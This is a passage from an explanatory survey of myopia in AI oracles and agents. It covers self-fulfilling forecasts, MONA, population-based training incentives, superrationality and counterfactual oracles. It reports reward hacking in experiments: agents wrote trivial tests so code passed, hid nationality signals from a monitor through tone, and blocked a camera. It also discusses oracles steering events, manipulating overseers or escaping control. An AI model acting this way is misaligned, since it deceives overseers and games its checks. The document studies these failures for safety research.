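However, resetting an oracle erases its memory without changing its goal. An oracle whose goal is the accuracy of all the answers it will ever give still has a reason to make later questions easier, even if it will not remember having done so. It could write an answer that prompts an easy follow-up question for its successor to answer. A reset therefore makes the oracle myopic only if its goal excludes answers given after the reset.

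In the same paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered a high discount rate, which makes rewards lose value quickly with delay. In the two-question example, this means choosing a small w. But they objected that short-term goals can be chained together into long-term ones.

Suppose an oracle gives weight only to the present question and the next one. It expects its successor to exaggerate on the second question to make the third easier, losing 0.01 on the second. The oracle can prevent that loss by making the third question easy in advance, so that its successor has no reason to exaggerate. It therefore has a reason to influence the third question, even though it gives that question no weight. An oracle answering one question earlier would have a similar reason to influence what this one does. These incentives don't arise if each oracle gives the next question no weight.

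Designers could also define the episode by time, so that the oracle counts only what happens within, say, the next minute. Hudson and Treutlein are not optimistic that this would work for forecasting. If the oracle's score includes how accurate its unresolved forecasts currently look, it can raise that score immediately by making those forecasts more likely to prove accurate. If only resolved forecasts count, the oracle has no reason to forecast well on any question that takes longer than a minute to resolve. Developers might combine many one-minute forecasts into a longer one, but the oracle would still have a reason to influence which forecasts resolved within the minute and how they resolved.

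### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, proves a theorem about episodic myopia. They designed a reinforcement learner called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It maximises its reward within one episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

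The episode ends when the operator opens the door to the room. To gain power in the outside world, BoMAI would have to persuade the operator to go out and do something, but by then nothing the operator did could affect the rewards BoMAI maximizes. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a capable agent would seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any goal.

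BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, so it could still learn a false model in which events outside the room determine its present reward, and then try to influence those events. Cohen and colleagues call a model of the world benign if the episode's reward in it does not depend on anything that BoMAI's actions cause outside the room. BoMAI favours models that need less memory to compute. The theorem shows that, as this preference is strengthened, the probability that BoMAI will eventually settle on benign models and keep to them approaches one.

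The proof needs two main assumptions. The true account of BoMAI's surroundings must be among the models it considers, and any harmful model that predicts equally well must need more memory than the true one. The second assumption is plausible, since a harmful model has to represent the outside world as well as the room, but nobody has proved it. The guarantee also provides little assurance about the early episodes, when BoMAI may still hold a harmful model.

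Cohen and colleagues also argue that BoMAI would be generally intelligent. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the work, explains that this result depends critically on how BoMAI explores. It must seek out informative experiences, because the random exploration that works in simple settings fails in general ones. The algorithm is exactly defined but would take far too much computation to run. Cohen and colleagues hope that later designers can build its safety features into practical systems.

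BoMAI's operator has to grade each answer before leaving the sealed room, which is possible for a proof but not for a forecast of next year's oil price. An ordinary forecasting oracle's answer is graded only once the outcome is known, and the answer can affect the world in the meantime. BoMAI avoids this because the operator grades its answers immediately, but it still has an incentive to influence the operator's judgement.

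### Ignoring how other agents react

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed changing how the system makes decisions instead of when its episodes end. They started from causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. In their version, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent assumes that its choice has no effect on other agents' decisions or on its own later ones.

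In the earlier diagram, the oracle's answer influenced the event through its readers. An LCDT oracle deletes the arrow from the answer to the readers before it chooses. It can still know a great deal about its readers, but it assumes that its answer won't affect what they do. It therefore doesn't prefer one answer to another because of how people will react. It also treats later questions as fixed, because other people's decisions determine those too. Hudson and Treutlein consider following LCDT equivalent to consequence-blindness for an oracle, because a prediction can influence the world only through other agents.

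LCDT makes the oracle slightly inaccurate. With the earlier reaction f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, if the oracle assumes that people will behave as if they had seen a 50% forecast, it calculates and reports a 57.5% chance of a release. Once people have read that forecast, the true chance is about 59.4%. The expected quadratic loss is 0.2416, compared with 0.24 for the self-fulfilling forecast of 60%. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts the same trade-off for consequence-blind language models, which would be less well calibrated but probably easier to make safe.

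The oracle also has to identify which parts of the world are agents. If it classifies an automatic trading program as a mechanism instead, it will keep the causal arrow from its answer to the program, and it could use the program to move the market.

### Whether oracles are myopic anyway

These designs might be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced myopic oracles. A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post thought it "obviously" did, and asked why people spent so much effort comparing elaborate decision rules instead of using the default. The commenter had in mind a system that predicts how a given plan would turn out, or extrapolates from the current state of the world.

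There is a good case for this view. Giving up accuracy on one answer gains nothing on the others when the questions come from a file of past questions, so training would correct a predictor that tried it. Looking for chances to make such trades also takes extra computation. Hudson and Treutlein use a similar argument to suggest that training may favour oracles that report their honest estimates. An oracle that maximises its score needs those estimates too, but it must then work out what to report, and in training this extra work never changes the answer.

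Hudson and Treutlein replied to the commenter that myopia is more likely than not under the training they discuss, but that "there is no gradient pushing towards it". The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the system to lower its loss. One predictor might minimise its loss on the current question, and another its total loss over all the questions it will ever get. If the second predictor understands that it cannot influence a fixed file, both give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not push either towards becoming the other. The two would answer differently only once people began to act on their answers.

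Training on past data therefore penalises failed attempts at steering, but not a willingness to steer when it would work. Hudson and Treutlein add that nobody can currently guarantee myopia or test for it. Another commenter was developing tests for myopia in language models, but the main experiment was still under way and used a definition of myopia that not everyone accepted.

Another commenter thought that developers would easily lose myopia in practice, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's ratings of its replies. The first commenter agreed that a network trained to imitate something far-sighted is unlikely to be myopic, but did not consider such a network an oracle.

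The default view is most convincing for predictors that learn only from fixed records, and much weaker for systems that developers train by reinforcement over many connected questions. Those systems can get more reward by looking ahead, as the simulated recommender did when it polarised its users, so the developers would have to remove the reward for looking ahead themselves.

### Approving each step in advance

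In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Steering later questions is one such strategy, since one answer sets up the high score on another.

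Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it. With r₁ as the reward for the current step, the system learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose value. MONA sets γ to zero and adds a second term, so the system learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. A system trained this way can still follow long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

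In the product-launch example, ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce deleting the engineers' file before forecasting, because the deletion improves the oracle's score. Under MONA, the oracle would be rewarded for the deletion only if the overseer approved of it, and a sensible overseer would not. The overseer would approve of a search for the company's latest announcements, so the oracle would still learn to do research.

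Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference in terms of control incentives, using the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, because each lies on a path of arrows from its current action to a reward in its objective. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it might still try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

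### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same rewards.

The experiment closest to an oracle that makes its own questions easier is a programming exercise. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model grades whether the tests are correct, but not how thoroughly they cover the problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on the share of the tests it passes. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

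After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later its code just returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

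In the loan exercise, the agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, but was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

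The ordinary agent scored above that limit, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, and then to read the tone as a signal. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the switch did not affect its performance.

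The last setting is a grid, usually four squares by four, in which an agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An ordinary agent blocks the camera's view with one block and then pushes both blocks in, while a MONA agent pushes in only one. An agent that began by always blocking the camera also learned to stop when trained with MONA.

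When Farquhar and colleagues revised the paper a few months later, they reported that in one run of the loan exercise they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone, which shows that hidden signalling can arise even when there is no monitor to evade. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

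They also described an auction game that gave no clear result. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The bidders under ordinary training tried various ways of coordinating, but ended up bidding against each other, as they did under MONA.

These tests support the central claim in settings the researchers built to contain a tempting multi-step strategy. The language-model tasks had only two steps. In the grid, approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, sometimes with random errors added. An overseer of a powerful oracle would not have such a policy.

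### What counts as approval, and what it costs

MONA's protection depends on giving approval without using outcomes. In a variation on the loan exercise, Farquhar and colleagues judged each summary by giving it to an unchanging copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to base its decision on nationality. The optimisation was still myopic, but the approval now depended on the later reward.

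A forecast of the outcome can cause a similar problem. For example, an overseer might ask a prediction market how well each step will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would expect a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would approve the signal without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to predict each step's value personally and approve the step only if the reason for it is clear.

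MONA is hard to apply to an ordinary forecaster because the forecaster's reward usually depends on how the event turns out. If developers keep the quadratic loss as the immediate reward for the final answer, MONA can remove the incentive to sabotage the launch beforehand, but not the incentive to announce 65% instead of 60%. If the overseer graded the forecast before the event instead, the oracle would learn to match the overseer's opinion of what will happen.

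MONA also gives up good strategies that people cannot recognise in advance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, its Move 37 baffled expert onlookers and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA would find the best possible strategy if approval were perfect, and would do at least as well as an expert if approval were based on how well that expert would do after each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically earns more reward than MONA does in either case. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

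Developers can trade some safety for performance by letting the system count rewards a few steps ahead before approval takes over. In the grid, longer horizons usually improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. Counting several steps also brings back the chaining problem of 2012, because rewards beyond the horizon shape the system's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards it counts. A longer horizon can also reduce performance. In a simple decision problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

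## Where myopia falls short

A myopic oracle can still do harm through how it answers the current question, and myopic training may not produce a myopic system. Here, "myopic" again means limited to the current episode, which in some of the experiments is a single round of a game.

### Answers that make themselves true

Myopia doesn't stop an oracle from preferring an answer that makes itself true. In the war example, a myopic oracle that maximised its expected score would still choose the 80% forecast over the 30% one, because it scores better within the episode.

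In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein reply that an oracle might work out the probability of each outcome and report it, rather than maximise its expected score. Both approaches earn the same score on past data. Such an oracle would have no reason to exaggerate and no preference for either war forecast. Its choice between the two would then depend on something else, perhaps which one it found first, so it might still forecast the war and help to start it.

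A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, which leaves it with only one correct answer. But to calculate that answer, it has to assume something about what people have read. It might know that people consult an oracle but not recognise that it is that oracle. It would then have to predict what it takes to be another oracle's forecast, which itself depends on predicting another forecast, and the calculation could end at any of the fixed points. To avoid this, Hudson and Treutlein suggest having the oracle assume that people have read a simpler system's forecast.

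The choice of that simpler system could matter a great deal. In the bank example, an oracle that assumes people have read a forecast of 50% would report a 48% chance of a run, and once people read that, the true chance would be 45%. An oracle that assumes they have read 80% would report 82%, and the true chance would be 84%. Neither oracle is trying to influence the bank, but whoever sets the assumed forecast largely decides how likely the run is.

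Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a predictor with no concept of itself could make a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose predictor A forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. A has information that an important official is about to consult predictor B, whose forecasts have always come true. A story in which B is wrong would be implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the ending. The official in the story then acts differently, so A revises the ending too. The revisions stop when B's forecast and the ending agree.

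When a reader asked for the details, Maxwell worked through the argument and concluded that this wasn't certain to happen, because a change that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. A fixed point would still be among the most plausible stories, so a good search would tend to find one. He also described a simpler route, in which operators keep asking the same question and the machine takes account of how people reacted to its last answer. Its forecasts can then move step by step towards a fixed point, as the simple learner's did.

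Honest reporting and consequence-blindness address the worry that an oracle will deliberately steer events within an episode, but its forecasts could still be self-fulfilling by accident.

### From a myopic objective to a myopic system

Training on past questions doesn't push an oracle towards myopia. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger say that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, which is myopia in how the finished system thinks.

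Xu and Hubinger argue that even a truly myopic system can have a dangerous goal, because any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. A system might behave well only because it aims, in each episode, to do well by the standards of its training. They think this is unlikely in practice because the goal seems more complicated than most that developers would train for. They also don't expect training to have a path to it on which every small step improves performance.

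Training over several steps brings a further risk. A system that learns to value later steps within an episode may come to care about later events in general, and nothing in training teaches it to stop caring when the episode ends. The best reply is that a far-sighted system has to do more reasoning. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, discusses this argument. A far-sighted system has to decide to play along with training, for example, while a system that simply wants what training rewards can skip that step. The reasoning saved is a reason to expect myopia from a predictor that learns only from past questions, but its size is uncertain.

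### A reward that comes one round late

Some training set-ups produce far-sighted behaviour even though every learner in them has a myopic objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a recommender drives away users who are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

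The main test is a game that a learner plays against its own earlier moves. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The moves are named after those in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its earlier self. A myopic learner should defect every time, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

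The basic learner has one adjustable number, which sets its chance of defecting, and it cannot see its previous move. It passed the test when Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and gave later rewards zero weight.

They then added population-based training, a method in which many learners train side by side. Every few rounds, an outer loop compares the learners' rewards in the latest round and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes how fast each one learns. The learners' own training remained myopic and the rewards stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate.

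The reason is that the outer loop and the learners' own training make different comparisons. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c in every round. Its expected reward is

c − c/2 − ½ = (c − 1)/2,

because it gains 1 whenever it cooperated in the round before and loses ½ whenever it cooperates now. A learner that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4, and one that never cooperates averages −0.5. The learner's own training compares two moves in the same round, where defecting always pays ½ more, and so it lowers c. The outer loop compares whole learners, each of which lives with the effects of its own past moves, and so it favours a higher c.

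Larger populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Failures were also more common when the outer loop acted more often.

The failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every round, so that its horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected in the previous round. The original is now the worst of the five, so the outer loop replaces it with the copy, and the number of defectors stays at two. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and this correlation affects which learners the outer loop selects.

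Two further experiments separated the explanations. When an outer loop trained by REINFORCE replaced population-based training, cooperation appeared only if the loop added up rewards over more than one round. Q-learning, which here averaged the rewards that had followed each move, could fail by learning to cooperate even without an outer loop. It usually makes the move with the higher average and tries a random one 10% of the time. Whenever the average for defecting moves ahead, the learner defects repeatedly, gets a reward of −½ each time after the first, and the average falls again. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only because the researchers gave it an initial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its first previous move to "cooperate". Without those conditions it always learned to defect, so the result is better evidence that Q-learning can fail this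 way than that it usually does.

Another version of the test is closer to an oracle. In each round, a predictor forecasts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. Raising that forecast from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's average loss but removes the other number's variance from the next round's loss. That variance would be 1 if the two numbers varied equally. Ordinary training produced honest forecasts, but selection within large populations often did not.

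The same thing could happen without deliberate population-based training. Suppose a company runs several versions of an oracle and keeps the one with the best record on live questions. In the earlier two-question example, the honest version has a total loss of 0.44, and the version that exaggerates to get an easier question has 0.26. The company would keep the version that exaggerates, even though it had trained both to minimize loss on one question at a time.

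### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and after each step they move every learner to the next copy. A learner that cooperates still reduces its own immediate reward, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperation therefore no longer makes a learner score better than its rivals, so the outer loop is no more likely to copy it.

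In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of only ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating.

The remedy failed in a more complicated experiment. The researchers simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what the recommender showed them. The recommender learned to predict which article each user would choose. When the researchers added population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, the predictions improved sooner. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user within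 a few hundred steps.

The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the relevant finding is how selection changed it. Selection increased drift among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of choices correctly and reduced it among less accurate ones.

Context swapping had no clear effect on the drift here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the environments had become so different that a recommender suited to one audience did badly with the next. The problem would be worse for an oracle, because there is only one world to forecast. Developers could rotate copies between separate groups of users, but the method assumes that the copies don't influence each other, and events and rumours would spread between the groups.

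### Cooperation between episodes

A system that cares only about its own episode might still act as if it cared about others. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that gives a system 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic system that treats the other episodes as fixed will press it. But a myopic system that believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does will refrain. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it expects 0.

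Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning superrationality. The system's choice is evidence about what its predecessor chose, even though it didn't cause that choice. The evidence doesn't have to be strong. If pressing the button raises the probability that the predecessor pressed it by more than 10 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds the 1 point gained.

An oracle could reason in the same way about easier questions. In the two-question example, exaggerating adds 0.01 to the present loss and reduces the next loss by 0.19. An oracle that hadn't yet seen its question would exaggerate if doing so raised the probability that its predecessor had exaggerated by more than about 5.3 percentage points. This equals the threshold for w, the weight on the next question, so a correlation between episodes can have the same effect as putting weight on future losses.

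An oracle that has already read its question knows how hard the question is, so exaggerating can't give it favorable evidence about its predecessor. It would still exaggerate only if it followed a theory such as functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning. Hudson and Treutlein see a greater danger when people will ask more questions before the current one resolves. The later answers could still help the current forecast come true, and an oracle that helps its predecessors has reason to expect help from its successors.

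Uncertainty about which episode it is in has a similar effect on a system. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth. A system that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past the thousandth will not press the button, to protect its own score. Xu and Hubinger also show that two myopic players will cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma if there is an even chance that the game swaps their moves, because each may be defecting against itself.

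*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 forum post, argues that a myopic training process selects against such cooperation, because cooperating lowers reward in the present episode and training moves the system away from whatever does that. The result for REINFORCE in Krueger's game fits this claim. A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post expected defection where training rewards individual actions and some collusion where it selects whole policies, which matches the experiments. But this argument covers only systems that face such choices in training, and a system trained on a file of past questions faces none.

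Xu and Hubinger suggest building in what they call a dumb decision theory. Such a system would always defect against its copies, always think it knew who and where it was, and never turn itself into a different kind of system. Causal decision theory meets some of these conditions but fails the last, because a causal reasoner can often expect to do better by becoming one that cooperates. One reader worried about relying on keeping very capable systems dumb in selected ways. *IID vs Myopia* treats this as a matter of definition. If a system could bargain across its separate decisions, it would move towards full far-sightedness, and the distinction between myopic and far-sighted systems would disappear.

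Current language models can produce superrational arguments. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models playing a game cooperated more when they were told that the other player was more similar to them. A second model checked their written reasoning for 17 possible justifications and found superrational ones in up to 96% of cases. Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the other player as an independent decision-maker. The experiment concerns two players in one game, so it doesn't show that a model would sacrifice its score during training to help a later version of itself. An appendix to *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the possibility that a model would do this to make later training examples more predictable, but the paper doesn't test it.

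### Imitating far-sighted people

A language model that predicts one word at a time can be entirely myopic and still write a far-sighted plan, because far-sighted people wrote much of the text it learned from. Suppose a columnist has bet against a bank and writes that it is about to fail. A model that continues his column accurately will predict a run on the bank, as he would, and readers may believe it. The prediction serves the columnist's plan even though the model gains nothing from the run.

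Xu and Hubinger point out that a myopic imitator would never give a person a simple plan just to make them easier to imitate later. If it copies a careful human well, it should be about as safe as that human. But it may misunderstand what it is copying, and myopia does not correct that kind of mistake. In Xu and Hubinger's example, a system sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

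The commenter who thought oracles were obviously myopic didn't count imitators as oracles, and added that when imitating a far-sighted person is useful, the far-sightedness is usually the reason. Excluding imitators is a good answer for an oracle that states only a probability. Such an oracle has to model a company's managers and their plans to forecast a product launch, but a forecast of 60% doesn't imitate anything those managers would have written. The answer is weaker for an oracle that writes reports and advice, since these can carry over the purposes of the people whose writing it learned from.

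Developers may also want an AI that makes long-range plans, and try to get one by training on short episodes. Carlsmith argues in his report that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether the episodes are long or short.

### Whether the overseer does the work

A system that learns exactly the objective its developers chose can still pursue distant effects if that objective includes someone's estimate of them. *Non-myopia stories* calls such objectives implicitly non-myopic and refers to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) criticises the general kind of training that MONA later used, in which an overseer approves each step without waiting for the outcome.

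Ngo argues that any safety in this arrangement comes from the overseer. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval for taking action a in situation s. An ordinary far-sighted learner would prefer the same actions if it received the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation),

where γ is the weight on the next step. Suppose the overseer gives a web search 0.8 and the best answer available afterwards 0.9, with γ equal to 1. The equivalent reward is −0.1 for the search and 0.9 for the answer, which add up to 0.8, the approval for the search. Every approval function has a matching reward of this kind, so Ngo concludes that myopic training doesn't inherently prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. He grants that the equivalence assumes a system that can't tamper with its training. A reader noted that it also fails if rewards may depend only on outcomes.

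He also thinks that myopic training makes systems less useful, because anyone who approved AlphaGo's moves one by one would already have to understand them. Even overseers who can judge well, he argues, can be manipulated. In his example, a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph is the start of a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may sway her. If she can't predict in that much detail, she also can't approve plans whose value depends on details, such as the choice of bolts for a rocket.

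One reader replied that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophic plan the best one, because the system searches for whatever scores highest. A small error in approval is less likely to do so, because a person would still have to approve the catastrophic steps. The reader gave the example of a boat-racing game in which the boat went round in circles, which a person judging its moves would not have approved. The reader added that nobody can wait a hundred years for the outcome of a plan, so somebody has to predict it, and an overseer with AI assistance could be more capable than the system under training. Ngo and the reader agreed that their main difference was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

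The later MONA experiments give some support to both, because approval prevented the two-step exploits, but only when the approval didn't depend on the later outcome.

Ngo's objection matters less for oracles than for agents. He was writing about systems that act in the world, and he says his arguments apply less to systems that only propose ideas. A forecaster trained on questions whose answers are already known gets its score from the recorded outcome, so it doesn't need an overseer to judge its steps.

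### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models look beyond the next word, a question about step myopia. In *Steering Behaviour*, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment (2022) asked models to choose at random between two replies labelled A and B, one offensive and false, the other harmless. They measured only the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. A model that avoided the letter of the offensive reply seemed to be looking ahead to the words that would follow.

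They used 1,088 such prompts on four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Three of the four clearly favoured the harmless reply's letter. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, and neither did the InstructGPT models when both replies were of the same kind. Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a myopic model could produce the same result if it had learned to avoid any letter next to offensive text, regardless of what it would write afterwards. They announced a further experiment to compare prompts that call for only the letter with prompts that call for the whole reply. Stronger avoidance in the second case would suggest that the models look ahead.

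They also proposed a test for models that have only learned to predict text, which is closer to how an oracle might steer. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text. It is followed by ordinary English 9,999 times, and once by a rare symbol and then a long row of the letter "a". After "this", a myopic model should give the symbol a very low probability. A model that favoured the symbol would be sacrificing accuracy on one prediction to make the later ones easy.

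In the 2023 post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger proposed giving language models the game from his 2020 paper, but he reported no results. The game tests learning methods, so it is hard to use on a finished model, which needs some other way to be given its goal. Explaining the game in a prompt would be easy, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Krueger preferred to train the model further on the game, rewarding it only for the present round. If it still learned to cooperate, he would consider that fairly strong evidence that the model was "malign", and would advise against releasing it until someone had investigated.

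He saw two problems with the plan. A model might cooperate because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A capable model might also recognise such a simple test, especially since it had probably read the paper. A commenter suggested using an invented language to get far enough from the training text that imitation couldn't explain the result.

Some newer tests that seem relevant measure only a model's stated choices. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses "myopic-reward" questions, which offer choices such as taking a quiz now for $1 or in a week for $2. A model with no concern for later episodes could easily answer that it would wait.

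*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models playing 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperated in the early rounds and defected in the last, when the other player could no longer respond. Those models were taking later rounds into account. But they had access to the number of rounds and every earlier move, so the whole game was one episode for them, and an episodically myopic system could have played the same way.

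## Counterfactual oracles and other ways to cut the link

If an oracle can affect the world only through its answers, it can't influence an event when nobody reads its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this fact in a design called the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer before the event is settled.

They assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and could print at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. A safe design must remove the reward for any such answer while still rewarding accurate ones.

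### Hiding some of the answers

Each question is a separate episode with four steps:

1. The operators ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event determines whether people will see the answer.
3. Usually they will. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer instead, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic program waits for the outcome, scores the answer and ends the episode.

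The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)².

Suppose the expected share price is £100 if nobody reads the forecast, with a variance of 100. If investors do read a forecast of o, the expected price becomes 30 + 0.8o, so the self-fulfilling forecast is £150. The system hides one answer in a hundred. The oracle's expected reward is then

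−0.01 × [(o − 100)² + 100],

which is −1 for a forecast of £100 and −26 for a forecast of £150. The other 99 cases contribute nothing, whatever investors do. The oracle therefore forecasts £100, and an answer that talked people into releasing it would earn nothing extra.

Investors who read the £100 forecast will push the expected price to £110, so the oracle's answer is wrong for the people who see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in a small experiment, where they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only cases where the forecast was hidden. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden, but not when people read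 it.

The oracle must not be able to influence the random event, because it would score better if its answers were never hidden (with the negative scores above) or always hidden (with positive scores). It also must not know in advance which answers will be hidden. If it knew that people would read an answer, its reward would give it no reason to make that answer accurate.

The scoring rule matters if the operators also let the oracle choose what to predict. Suppose they ask for the most likely price and its probability. Under the ordinary quadratic loss, the oracle could name an absurd price, give it a probability of zero and score perfectly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore use a rule under which an honest forecaster's expected score rises with the probability of the outcome it names.

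### The same idea as a training method

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, observed that in machine learning this design amounts to online supervised learning on randomly chosen cases, where "online" means that training continues while people use the system. In those cases the answer is hidden and cannot affect the outcome, so training cannot reward the system for influencing it.

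Training on cases where the answer stays hidden can distinguish an oracle that allows for its readers' reactions from one that ignores them, which training on old records can't do. In the share example, an oracle that allowed for those reactions would forecast £150 and score badly in the hidden cases. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that this training teaches the oracle to predict as though its answer will stay hidden, even when that is unlikely.

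The method is slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 500 training cases takes 50,000 questions, and the developers have to wait for each outcome. They also have to choose the hidden answers at random, because if they hid only answers to unimportant questions, the oracle would get no training on the important ones.

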